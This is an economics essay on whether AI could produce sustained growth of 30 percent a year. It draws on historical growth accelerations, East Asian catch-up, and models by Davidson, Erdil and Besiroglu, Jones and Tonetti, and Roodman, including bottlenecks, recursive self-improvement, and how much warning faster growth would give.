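In the richest group of countries, shrinking lowers long-run growth by only 0.37 percentage points a year. If these frontier economies never shrank, and instead grew every year at their average rate for growing years, their long-run growth would rise from 2.83 to 3.8 percent a year. Even without shrinking, long-run growth of 10 percent a year would require average growth in growing years to be more than two and a half times as high as it has been, and growth of 30 percent about eight times as high.

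Even 3.8 percent overstates the rate at the frontier, because the richest group includes countries such as Japan and Singapore, which were far behind the frontier in 1950 and could grow by copying. In the 18 Western countries the growing rate was only 3.06 percent. Pritchett instead groups countries by their income at the start of the postwar data. The richest tenth grew by an average of 2.15 percent a year, and the fastest of them, Norway, by 2.89 percent.

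Good years also include recoveries from bad ones, so an economy without slumps would probably have weaker good years. In the bell-curve model, removing every fluctuation from the richest group leaves growth at its average of 2.83 percent. Some slumps do permanent damage, so avoiding them would probably raise growth above that average, but to less than 3.8 percent.

In 1820–1870, Western countries' average growth rate in the years when their economies grew was about 2.5 percentage points above their long-run growth rate. By 1950–2008 the difference was half a point, so they had far less to gain from avoiding years when their economies shrank.

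Growth rates averaged over longer periods show no sign of faster growth either. Pritchett compares each country's best and worst ten-year growth rates since 1950. In countries that began with more than half of American income, the two rates never differed by more than four percentage points. Very fast and very bad decades both occur in poorer countries. In the poorest 80 percent, the median difference was 7.1 points.

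### What came before accelerations that lasted

Hausmann and colleagues found 83 accelerations after 1950 in which growth rose by at least two percentage points, to 3.5 percent or more, for eight years. Such accelerations were common. Of the 110 countries studied, 60 had at least one, and a typical country had about a 25 percent chance of starting one in any decade. Growth rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points, which left output almost 40 percent higher after eight years than it would otherwise have been.

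For the 69 accelerations with a long enough later record, counting those after which growth stayed at 2 percent or more as lasting, their lists give:

| Growth per head before the acceleration | Accelerations | Number that lasted | Share that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| 0 to 2% a year | 32 | 18 | 56% |
| 2% a year or more | 22 | 12 | 55% |

Two thirds of the accelerations that lasted began in countries that had been growing by less than 2 percent a year or shrinking. Countries that were already growing faster were hardly more likely to keep their gains. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that a lasting acceleration must follow a period of fast growth, at least for countries that can catch up. The test is somewhat biased toward slow-growing countries, because a country already growing at 5 percent has to reach 7 percent to count as accelerating. This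 affects the number of fast-growing countries in the table more than the share of them that kept growing.

The list of accelerations also depends on the averaging period and the dataset. Averaging over five years instead of eight raises the number from 83 to 125, while averaging over ten lowers it to 37. The largest acceleration in the list is Haiti's in 1990, when growth supposedly rose from −2.3 to 12.7 percent a year, but in World Bank data Haiti's output per head fell 5 percent a year. The two datasets agree on most accelerations, though often not on the exact date.

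The test also misses gradual accelerations, because it requires a sudden rise in growth. Gootjes and colleagues point out that it finds no acceleration in India after the early 1990s, because India's growth never rose by two percentage points at once. Britain's Industrial Revolution would fail the test as well, since growth in GDP per head stayed far below 3.5 percent.

### Predicting accelerations and making them last

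Hausmann and colleagues then tried to predict when accelerations would begin. A large rise in export prices relative to import prices increased the probability of one by 4.4 percentage points, and a change of political regime increased it by 5.3 points. Moves toward autocracy had a larger effect (10.8 points) than moves toward democracy (2.9 points).

Economic reform and moves toward democracy made lasting accelerations more likely. Financial liberalization and favorable export prices predicted only accelerations that faded, as one would expect if a lending boom or a temporary windfall had paid for the growth.

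None of this helped much in forecasting accelerations. When an acceleration was beginning, the main model gave it an average probability of only 10 percent, compared with 6.6 percent across the whole sample. About 85 percent of accelerations did not closely follow an economic liberalization, and fewer than one in five liberalizations led to an acceleration.

Later researchers had little more success. Peruzzi and Terzi (2018), in *Growth Accelerations Strategies*, studied 135 accelerations between 1962 and 2002, looking for unusually large changes in conditions such as investment, inflation, economic policy and export demand in the two years before growth rose. Deep recessions and major policy changes often came before accelerations, but they also frequently occurred without one following. The strongest accelerations followed the removal of a few important obstacles, and attempts to change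 everything at once did no better. Richer countries had fewer accelerations but gained more from them.

Accelerations often follow a recession, which is the opposite of the fast spell that would have to come first if fast growth were a precondition. This may be partly because the data count recoveries as accelerations. Pritchett uses the same general method for dating accelerations and finds 153 in 125 countries. In 84 cases, GDP per head started at least 15 percent below an earlier peak, and in 39 of those it had still not returned to the peak by the end of the acceleration. Growth in Zambia, for instance, accelerated by five percentage points in 1994 and stayed higher for 16 years, yet in 2010 income per head was still below its 1968 level.

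Pritchett also estimates how much each acceleration added to GDP per head. The benchmark is the growth expected from a country's previous growth and its income relative to the United States, based on how other countries grew in the same years. About 30 of the 153 accelerations raised GDP per head to more than 50 percent above the level implied by this benchmark, while 31 left it below that level. Ghana's growth accelerated to 4.07 percent after 2002, but its benchmark was 4.17 percent because poor countries in general were doing well, so Ghana gained nothing relative to similar countries.

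Another approach is to study how long fast growth lasts once it has begun. Its advantage, according to an IMF (2015) summary of this research, is that it uses information about what a country does throughout a growth spell, not just at the turning points. Berg, Ostry and Zettelmeyer (2012), in *What makes growth sustained?*, examined 140 countries and found that growth spells lasted longer where incomes were more equal, institutions were more democratic and the economy exported more manufactured goods. An earlier version, *What Makes Growth Sustained?* (2008), reports that even moderate macroeconomic instability shortened spells. These are associations, and some of the causation may run the other way, since sustained growth can make politics and prices more stable.

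A fast spell could cause later growth by raising investment. Hausmann and colleagues find that investment as a share of output rises about 15 percent during an acceleration. *Drivers of Investment Accelerations*, a study of 93 economies between 1950 and 2022, identifies economic reform and good institutions as important drivers of lasting rises in investment. It is therefore unclear whether an investment boom itself contributes to later growth or whether reform causes both the boom and the growth.

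### East Asian catch-up growth

Some of the longest and fastest accelerations happened in East Asia. Hausmann and colleagues give these growth rates for GDP per head:

| Country and starting year | Growth before, % a year | Growth over the next eight years, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1958 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Taiwan, 1961 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| South Korea, 1962 | 0.6 | 6.9 |
| Singapore, 1969 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
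| China, 1978 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| South Korea, 1984 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| Thailand, 1986 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| China, 1990 | 4.2 | 8.0 |

Total output grew faster than output per head. Japan's population was growing 1 percent a year, so 9 percent growth in output per head meant about 10 percent growth in total output.

East Asia differed mostly in how long such growth continued. Half of all rapid growth episodes in Pritchett's data lasted nine years or less, and his method allows no episode shorter than eight. Taiwan's lasted from 1962 to 1994 and left its GDP per head at more than five times the benchmark. South Korea's began in 1962 and sped up in 1982, and China's began in 1977 and sped up in 1991. Growth often remained high even after it slowed. Taiwan still grew about 3.5 percent a year after 1994.

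Averages this high require many years of fast growth. If Japan averaged 9 percent and never exceeded 15 percent in a single year, the bound from the first section implies that its economy grew more than 5 percent in at least 40 percent of years. The real share was probably much higher. If annual growth averages 8 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, about as much variation as in Britain during the Industrial Revolution, it exceeds 5 percent in five years out of six and 10 percent in one year out of four, and output almost never falls. For the Western countries after 1950, the same kind of calculation gives growth above 5 percent in only about one year in seven.

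Less shrinking cannot explain growth this fast. Pritchett reproduces figures from North, Wallis and Weingast showing that developing countries grew by an average of 5.4 percent in the years when they grew. A typical developing country that never shrank would have grown about 5.4 percent a year, well short of the rates in the table. East Asian economies must therefore have grown much faster in their good years than other countries did in theirs. Broadberry and Wallis's finding that long-run growth improves mainly through less shrinking describes the West's gradual rise, but not the fastest growth on record.

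Good years could be so fast because these countries started far behind. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called this the "advantages of backwardness". A poor country can buy machines and adopt methods that richer countries took generations to develop. It can also move workers from farms into factories and give each worker far more equipment before extra equipment stops paying off. A simple formula captures the effect:

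growth = frontier growth + c × log(frontier income / own income)

where log is the natural logarithm and c measures how quickly a country closes the gap. Suppose the frontier grows 2 percent a year and c is 2.6. A country with a tenth of frontier income then grows 8 percent a year, one with half of frontier income grows 3.8 percent, and one at the frontier grows 2 percent. At the frontier the logarithm is zero, so being good at catching up adds nothing.

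The gap makes catch-up possible but does not guarantee it, and for many countries c has been close to zero. Pritchett finds that countries outside the richest fifth grew by an average of 1.6 percent a year after 1950, more slowly than the richest fifth. In 13 of them, GDP per head stagnated or fell.

Catch-up growth also ends when a country reaches the frontier. If a country with a tenth of frontier income could sustain 8 percent growth, it would catch up with a frontier growing at 2 percent in about 40 years. Relative to the frontier, even three decades of East Asian growth were a very long level effect, which raised incomes lastingly but did not permanently raise the growth rate.

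### What East Asia shows about a frontier economy

East Asian growth shows that an economy can build factories, install equipment and train workers quickly enough to grow close to 10 percent a year for a long time. This refutes the argument that no society could reorganize itself at that speed. South Korea and China also went from growth below 2 percent to almost 7 percent without a decade of fast growth beforehand, so growth can accelerate greatly and abruptly when the means for it already exist.

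A frontier economy must invent the technology that a follower can import, and the East Asian cases provide no evidence on how quickly it can do so. The East Asian countries also sold their goods to a much larger world market, so their industries could expand faster than their own people's incomes. The world economy as a whole cannot grow this way because it has no outside customers.

The postwar records also contain nothing close to 30 percent. Apart from the doubtful figure for Haiti, the highest eight-year average among the 83 accelerations is 11.7 percent per head, in Botswana from 1969, when diamond mining was starting there. The United States, the usual example of a frontier economy, appears on the list once. Its growth rose from 0.9 to 3.9 percent a year in 1961, and Hausmann and colleagues count the acceleration among those that lasted because growth then stayed at 2 percent or more.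 But Pritchett puts average American growth since 1950 at 2.1 percent, so an American acceleration could pass this test even if growth then returned to its normal rate.

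## Why AI is expected by some to produce growth of 30 percent a year

No country has kept up growth of 30 percent a year, so forecasts of it rest mainly on economic theory. Two reviews developed the current argument. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asked whether gross world product could grow more than 30 percent a year by 2100. He concluded that this was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. They estimated about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

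Most economists have expected growth far below 30 percent a year. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, the average forecast for growth in output per head up to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, and every expert gave a 90 percent chance that it would stay below 5 percent. But the survey did not mention advanced AI, and the respondents did not consider themselves specialists in forecasting this far ahead.

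### Labor, capital and ideas

A simple production function shows why AI might matter so much:

output = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

K is capital, L is labor, A is the level of technology or "ideas", and a is about one third. Doubling capital and labor together doubles output, because a second set of identical factories with identical staff can reuse the first set's designs and produce as much. If ideas improve as well, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns.

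An economy can invest its output in more machines or more research, but not in more people. Doubling the number of machines alone raises output by only 26 percent, because the same workers have to run them all. Research also has diminishing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu use a US estimate implying that permanently doubling research spending eventually makes A about 25 percent higher than it would otherwise be (a factor of 2^0.32).

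Suppose, then, that spending on machines and on research both double. Output eventually rises by a factor of

2^β × 2^0.32

where β is the combined exponent on all the inputs that investment can multiply. When machines are the only such input, β is one third and output rises by a factor of 1.57. Output has not doubled, so it can't pay for another doubling of investment, and growth from this source fades. Long-run growth then depends on the number of workers and researchers. If that number rises at a steady rate, output also settles into steady growth.

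In Davidson's account, growth used to accelerate because better ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, families in the richest countries began having fewer children as incomes rose, which ended this feedback loop. Growth in output per head at the frontier has stayed near 2 percent a year since about 1900, even though the number of researchers has grown exponentially.

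AI systems that could do everything workers do would restore the loop, because firms could build them out of output, as they build machines. Labor would then become accumulable, and β would rise to about 1. Doubling investment would raise output by a factor of 2.5, more than enough for the next doubling, so growth would speed up. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes this as letting capital "self-replicate". AI would not have to replace all labor, since any β above 0.68 gives increasing returns.

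Erdil and Besiroglu find the same prediction across many standard growth models. These models share the assumption that AI can replace workers almost everywhere, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that the forecast relies on using these models well outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### A workforce that grows by investment

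Very fast growth doesn't strictly require new ideas. In their second argument, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology constant and let the economy invest only in ordinary capital and AI workers. Their result implies that, before depreciation,

growth = 30% × s × ($150,000 / c)^0.7

where s is the share of output saved and c is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work. They estimate c at about $15,000, from the price of chips and a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. A savings rate of 20 percent, which is ordinary for a Western country, then gives growth of 30 percent a year for as long as the conditions last.

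The result depends heavily on c. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is 6 percent before depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the cost of computation halves roughly every two and a half years, so a tenfold error in c would delay explosive growth by only about eight years. The estimate also leaves out robots. If every AI worker needed a machine costing $100,000, about the price of a welding robot, growth would be 7 percent.

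Depreciation is a more serious problem than they suggest. They treat it as negligible, but they price chips as if each lasted three years, so the economy would have to replace about a third of its AI workers every year. They calculate that with depreciation of 30 percent, the required savings rate is 40 percent. East Asian countries have saved that much, but the world as a whole normally saves far less.

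### A one-off gain from automation

Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument is that automation could raise output enormously just once. Suppose AI takes over most tasks at almost no cost, while people still have to do a fraction f of them. How much output rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, the tasks are complements and the scarce ones hold back the total. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula is

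gain in output = (1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

With a tenth of tasks left and σ at 0.5, output rises a hundredfold.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) do a similar calculation in *Past Automation and Future A.I* and get (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)), which here is only tenfold. The difference comes entirely from what happens to the workers and equipment that automation frees. Erdil and Besiroglu move all of them into the remaining tasks, which then have ten times as many workers and machines. Jones and Tonetti leave the remaining tasks with the workers and machines they already had. The truth is probably in between, since many but not all office workers could retrain as nurses or electricians, and they couldn't all do so at once.

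The table applies both formulas to an economy in which a tenth of tasks remain:

| | Gain in output | Growth if it takes 10 years | Growth if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3, nobody moves | 2.7-fold | 10% a year | 3% a year |
| σ = 0.3, everyone moves | 27-fold | 39% a year | 12% a year |
| σ = 0.5, nobody moves | 10-fold | 26% a year | 8% a year |
| σ = 0.5, everyone moves | 100-fold | 58% a year | 17% a year |

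A tenfold rise in output over ten years means growth of about 26 percent a year. If growth then returns to 2 percent, it averages 6.4 percent over the fifty years that include the burst, 4.2 percent over the century that includes it, and 2 percent over the following century. People would be about eight times richer than they would have been without the burst. By the definition used for the historical cases, this is a level effect, not a sustained acceleration.

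Even a smaller acceleration would be unprecedented in the most technologically advanced economies. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy discussing a jump to 20 percent annual growth for ten years. Output would increase about sixfold in that decade, which would take about 92 years at 2 percent annual growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest previous level. Comparing output with its previous peak sensibly excludes recoveries, which account for many of the years of fast growth in the historical record. But one such year is enough, so a forecast of explosive growth could come true without a lasting change in the growth rate.

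### How common fast years would have to be

These forecasters argue from production functions rather than the frequency of good and bad years, so the analysis here applies Broadberry and Wallis's arithmetic to the growth paths they predict. Shrinking less would add almost nothing to growth in frontier economies, so years of fast growth would have to be the norm. Even if annual growth varied twice as much as it has in the richest countries since 1950, growth averaging 30 percent would hardly ever fall below 10 percent.

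The self-expanding workforce produces this pattern because each year's output pays for more workers the next year. One-off automation does so only until AI has taken over all the tasks it can. The two paths could look identical during the years of fast growth, but they differ in whether investment can keep multiplying every important input after the easy tasks have been automated.

Slumps would also lower average growth substantially again. If growth were normally 30 percent and output fell 10 percent in one year out of ten, average growth would drop to 26 percent. Avoiding such years would add four percentage points, several times what rich countries can gain from avoiding slumps now. But that gain exists only once fast growth is normal, so it can't explain how the economy reaches fast growth.

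### Tasks that stay hard to automate

Economists' main objection concerns the tasks AI can't do. Aghion, Jones and Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may be limited by what is "essential and yet hard to improve", however good we become at everything else. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by at most about 2 percent when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5 or lower. If AI did a third of the economy's work that way, including half of the work people are now paid for, GDP would rise by about 18 percent with σ at 0.3. These figures assume that nobody moves to other work. If everyone did, the second gain would be nearly 80 percent, which is large but still far from explosive growth.

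Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. They calibrate it in two ways:

| | Machines improve as in American business since 1950 | All machines improve as fast as computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Long-run outcome if the share of tasks needing people shrinks toward zero | Slow rise toward 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

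Infinite income is impossible, so the last entry means that growth becomes explosive and then the model stops being usable. The computer case starts in 2020 with about twice the growth that actually occurred, which probably makes its dates too early.

If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth in both cases eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people themselves improve. The earlier acceleration would then have been temporary, though possibly very long. In the slower calibration, all the paths look the same for about 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth during that time which path the economy was on.

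The slow case is less secure than its modest figure for 2075 suggests. In the model, long-run growth equals Φn / (1 − Φ), where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly growth leads to further growth. Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95, which with population growth of 1 percent gives the 19 percent in the table. If Φ were 0.8, long-run growth would be 4 percent, and if Φ were above 1, growth would explode. To estimate how quickly past automation happened, they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, which they call a heroic step. Halving the measured rate of automation cuts the estimated advantage of machines over people in American business from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They describe the draft as preliminary.

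Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that the large gains have to wait until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes the same view of the medium term. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

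Erdil and Besiroglu reply that weak links make automation look unimportant until it is nearly complete. If AI takes over one percent of the original tasks every year, σ is 0.5 and freed workers move to the remaining tasks, output grows 2 percent in the first year. Growth reaches 23 percent in the year when the share of tasks left to workers falls from 10 to 9 percent, and exceeds 30 percent a year once that share is below about 8 percent. Slow growth during the early decades of automation is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth later.

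The same example shows how much the reply depends on automating the last tasks. If AI never does the final tenth of tasks, growth peaks at 21 percent and then falls back. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this could happen if AI systems are hard to make reliable, because people would have to supervise them. If a quarter of tasks stayed with people and σ were one third, output would rise eightfold. They think it quite plausible that this would rule out explosive growth.

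They also argue that the transition can't easily last long enough to prevent growth of 30 percent a year. A ten-thousandfold rise in output spread over 80 years would mean growth of only 12 percent a year, but they think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible gap between the first noticeable economic effects and full automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) likewise expects earlier automation than Jones does, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Both forecasts are judgments about technology that the production function can't settle.

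### Falling returns to research

The difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI can add researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because an AI workforce could expand quickly without new ideas. Their argument depends on the accuracy of their estimate of what an AI worker costs, and better research is the most obvious way to lower that cost.

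Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine the part of research where AI might help most, the development of AI itself. They ask whether progress could accelerate without any increase in human researchers or computing power. In their model it does if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

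They estimate the first term at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources devoted to improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third term at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The condition then holds if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

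To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two models from the AI company Anthropic that are 16 points apart. In early 2025, around the time of the earlier model, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, and the researchers think even this is probably too high.

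At 9 percent, the product of the three terms is a little under 0.6. By the same equations, the feedback would more than double the progress from extra researchers and chips, but progress would still stop accelerating when those inputs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise as models improve, so it may not stay below the threshold.

They also describe how an acceleration could run out. Suppose training an AI model takes two equally expensive steps, and AI can improve the methods for only one of them. Even if the cost of that step falls to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. AI research then gets a "growth spurt", like the one-off gain from automating part of the economy. AI could also become far better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at the work that makes up most of GDP.

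In *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, two of the nine economists stress, however, that none of the evidence for these bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They call the calibration very loose. The gap between 9 and 15 percent is too small to be reassuring, because one of the two figures comes from engineers' impressions of their own productivity.

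### Slow investment and scarce resources

Chip factories, power stations and data centers take years to build. The research organization Epoch AI includes such delays in *GATE* (2025), a computer model in which investment buys chips and research that make AI more capable. AI then takes over more tasks, output rises, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Expanding the stock of chips or other capital quickly costs extra. Users choose their own assumptions, so the model is better suited to testing which ones matter than to producing a single forecast. It may make investment too easy, because an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to get the best outcome for everyone and, in the standard version, knows in advance what AI will be able to do.

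Erdil and Besiroglu answer the objection by pointing to China, whose economy sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and once reached about 15 percent. They argue that explosive growth would need only double that peak rate, and that AI could help do the building. But China was catching up with richer countries, so doubling its peak rate would be a bigger step for the whole world than it sounds.

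Investment can't increase the supply of land and energy indefinitely. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that the habitable land is nearly 70 times the area now built up. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before reaching these limits, even with no gain in resource efficiency.

Limits on land and energy leave room for explosive growth, but only for a short time. At 30 percent a year, output grows a hundredfold in less than 18 years and a thousandfold in about 26. Even with a workforce that could expand itself, growth this fast would last only two or three decades unless the economy learned to produce far more from the same land and energy. Output would still rise much more than it would from the one-off gain of partial automation, and it could stay at the higher level after growth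 slowed.

### Regulation

Governments could restrict the training of AI systems or require people to remain in charge in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to block explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards for allowing AI would be enormous and cheaper training would make a ban harder to enforce. They cite Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took both abroad anyway, and Parliament had lifted the restrictions by the 1840s.

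The British example shows that a country struggles to keep a valuable technology from its rivals, but restricting its use at home is different. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Opponents don't have to stop AI permanently to keep growth below 30 percent. If delays spread a tenfold gain over forty years, growth averages about 6 percent a year.

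### Land then, labor now

Some people expect explosive growth because they think AI would free the economy from its dependence on human labor. Bouscasse and colleagues describe a similar change in England, where coal made production less dependent on land, and land's weight in production fell from 0.54 to 0.29.

The formula for doubling investment allows a rough comparison. The exponent β covers every input that grows with output, which in England's case includes people, because higher incomes still led to larger families:

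| Economy | Inputs that grow with output | β | Eventual rise in output when these inputs and research double |
|---|---|---|---|
| England before coal | People and capital | 0.46 | 1.72-fold |
| England in 1860 | People and capital | 0.71 | 2.04-fold |
| A rich country today | Capital | 0.33 | 1.57-fold |
| AI replaces all workers | Capital and AI systems | 1 | 2.50-fold |

By this calculation, becoming less dependent on land took England just past the point where growth leads to faster growth. Soon afterwards, birth rates fell, and population was no longer an input that grew with output. The figures are only suggestive, because they apply a modern American estimate of the returns to research to a period when few people did research for a living, and because England's figure for 1860 is too close to the twofold threshold for the result to be firm.

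The comparison suggests two reasons why growth could accelerate much more this time. Fully replacing workers would take the economy well beyond the threshold. AI systems could also multiply as fast as factories can make chips, whereas a human population can hardly grow faster than about 3 percent a year.

History also suggests that removing one constraint tends to expose another. Once land mattered less, the supply of people became the limit, and growth settled at a few percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth rates rose about thirtyfold between the agricultural era and the point where population became the limit. From this single case, which is weak evidence for a probability, they estimate a 40 percent chance that a new bottleneck will appear before growth rises another tenfold. They lower that estimate after considering land, energy and capital directly.

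The parallel between coal and AI is weakest if production depends on tasks that AI can't do. Coal made land less important, but AI could make labor more important, because when everything else is cheap, the tasks that still need people make up most of the cost of production. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, labor's share of income falls to zero if AI can eventually do every task and rises to 100 percent if it can't.

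Labor's share of income is therefore one of the better signs of where the economy is heading, at least in the long run. For β to exceed 0.68, labor's weight in production would have to fall below about a third. According to the figures Jones and Tonetti use for American business, labor's share of income was 65 percent in 1950, 67 percent in 2000 and 58 percent in 2023.

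## Whether moderately fast growth must come first

If AI brings growth of 30 percent a year, several years of fast growth beforehand, say 10 percent, would be a useful warning. But an economy could in principle jump from 2 to 30 percent in a single year. Whether a warning is likely depends on how growth accelerates, and there are two main accounts of past accelerations. In one, the growth rate rises smoothly as the economy gets larger, while in the other it stays roughly level for a long time and then changes quickly.

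### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer tested the feedback loop between people and ideas that Davidson describes. If the loop operated before modern times, population growth should have sped up as the population rose. Kremer found this pattern in population estimates going back a million years. He also found that technology progressed faster in isolated societies that began with more people than in those that began with fewer.

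A curve of this kind eventually goes to infinity. Roodman (2020) recounts in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to world population in 1960, and it became infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman applied the idea to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Leaving out random shocks, his equation is roughly

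g = s × y^B

where g is the growth rate, y is GWP, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is constant. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. He estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half.

The equation also determines how fast growth accelerates. When output rises 1 percent, the growth rate rises by B percent of its current value. Output rises by g each year, so the growth rate rises by a proportion B × g each year, which gives

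rate of change of g = B × g²

The time growth takes to rise from g₁ to g₂ is therefore

(1/g₁ − 1/g₂) / B

With B at 0.55, the growth rate takes (33.3 − 3.3) / 0.55, or about 55 years, to rise from 3 to 30 percent. Rising from 10 to 30 percent takes about 12 years. The table shows how much these times depend on B. It illustrates the equation and is not a forecast.

| B | Time from 3 to 10 percent growth | Time from 10 to 30 percent growth | Total rise in output |
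|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 93 years | 27 years | 10,000-fold |
| 0.55 | 42 years | 12 years | 66-fold |
| 1 | 23 years | 7 years | 10-fold |

On this account there would be plenty of warning. But output would have risen 66-fold by the time growth reached 30 percent, and Erdil and Besiroglu think land and energy allow a hundredfold expansion without gains in efficiency. Growth that accelerated smoothly from today's rate might therefore run into physical limits soon after it became explosive.

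Roodman's full model includes random shocks, and its median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model also implies a 50 percent chance that annual growth reaches 30 percent by 2043. These dates look too early. For the curve to reach infinity in 2047, output should have been growing about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019, or about 3.7 percent a year. Starting the same curve from that rate puts infinite output about two decades later. Roodman acknowledges that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than his model predicts. One reason to expect this, covered in the previous section, is that people stopped having more children as they got richer.

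### Separate growth modes

The same model has also erred by predicting too little growth. When Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated later output, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high compared with the model's predictions, even though the data used to fit it by then included the earlier acceleration. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

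The researcher Ben Garfinkel leans toward the view that the Industrial Revolution was a phase transition, a relatively brief change from one pattern of growth to another, perhaps because some barrier fell or a new feedback loop began. One of his reasons is that it happened in Britain, while China, which was similarly advanced and had something like thirty times as many people, made little technological progress in the same period. Another is that coal removed the limit that plants and animals had set on energy use. One can defend Kremer's theory against the first point by treating the world as a single pool of ideas, but the theory still doesn't explain why the acceleration began in a small country.

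British growth accelerated much faster than Roodman's curve would suggest. Crafts and Mills estimate that trend growth of British GDP rose from 0.60 to 2.04 percent a year at a break in 1781. On Roodman's curve, with B at 0.55, the same rise would take more than 200 years. This is only weak evidence for a change of regime, because Crafts and Mills's method lets growth change only at breaks, so it could not have detected a gradual acceleration, and because Britain's growth did not depend only on the size of its own economy.

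Robin Hanson, also an economist, took the idea of separate regimes furthest in a 2000 paper. He described history as a series of growth modes (foraging, farming and industry), each with its own roughly constant growth rate. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes his extrapolation that, if the next transition resembles the earlier ones, the economy would end up doubling every two weeks or less. Even a much slower new mode, with output doubling every two years, would mean growth of 41 percent a year and twenty doublings in forty years.

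In Hanson's estimates, each past transition between growth modes took less time than the economy needed to double under the old mode. World output now doubles in about twenty years, so a similar transition could raise growth from 3 to 40 percent in less than two decades, and the economy might spend only a few of those years at moderately fast rates. But this generalizes from only two transitions, and Cold Takes acknowledges that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

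Someone who believes in phase transitions can still expect growth to speed up. Garfinkel thinks that if growth has jumped twice, it is more likely than not to jump at least once more. The two accounts differ less on whether growth will accelerate again than on when it might and how much warning there would be.

### Why ancient estimates don't settle it

Better estimates of ancient output could help decide between the two accounts, but the existing ones are too far apart in time and too uncertain. The first two points in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart, compared with nine years for the last two. The first point is a guess at the population in 10,000 BCE, 4 million, multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 per person.

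Like Britain's century averages, estimates this far apart can't show when growth sped up. If output grew 0.3 percent a year on average over three centuries, growth could have risen steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, or stayed at 0.1 percent for 150 years and then jumped to 0.5 percent.

Errors in the estimates matter even more. Suppose world output rose fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have risen about 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before the year 1. World population is thought to have risen only about 66-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1000 CE, so growth must have sped up well before the Industrial Revolution. But if output only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, it would have risen about a hundredfold in the earlier period at that rate, which is not far from the population figure. Whether growth was accelerating between the farming and industrial revolutions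 therefore depends heavily on a guess about the size of the economy in Roman times.

Garfinkel estimated B from world population up to 1700 and got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. The range includes zero, so the data are consistent with no acceleration, but he gives the result little weight because he doesn't trust the data.

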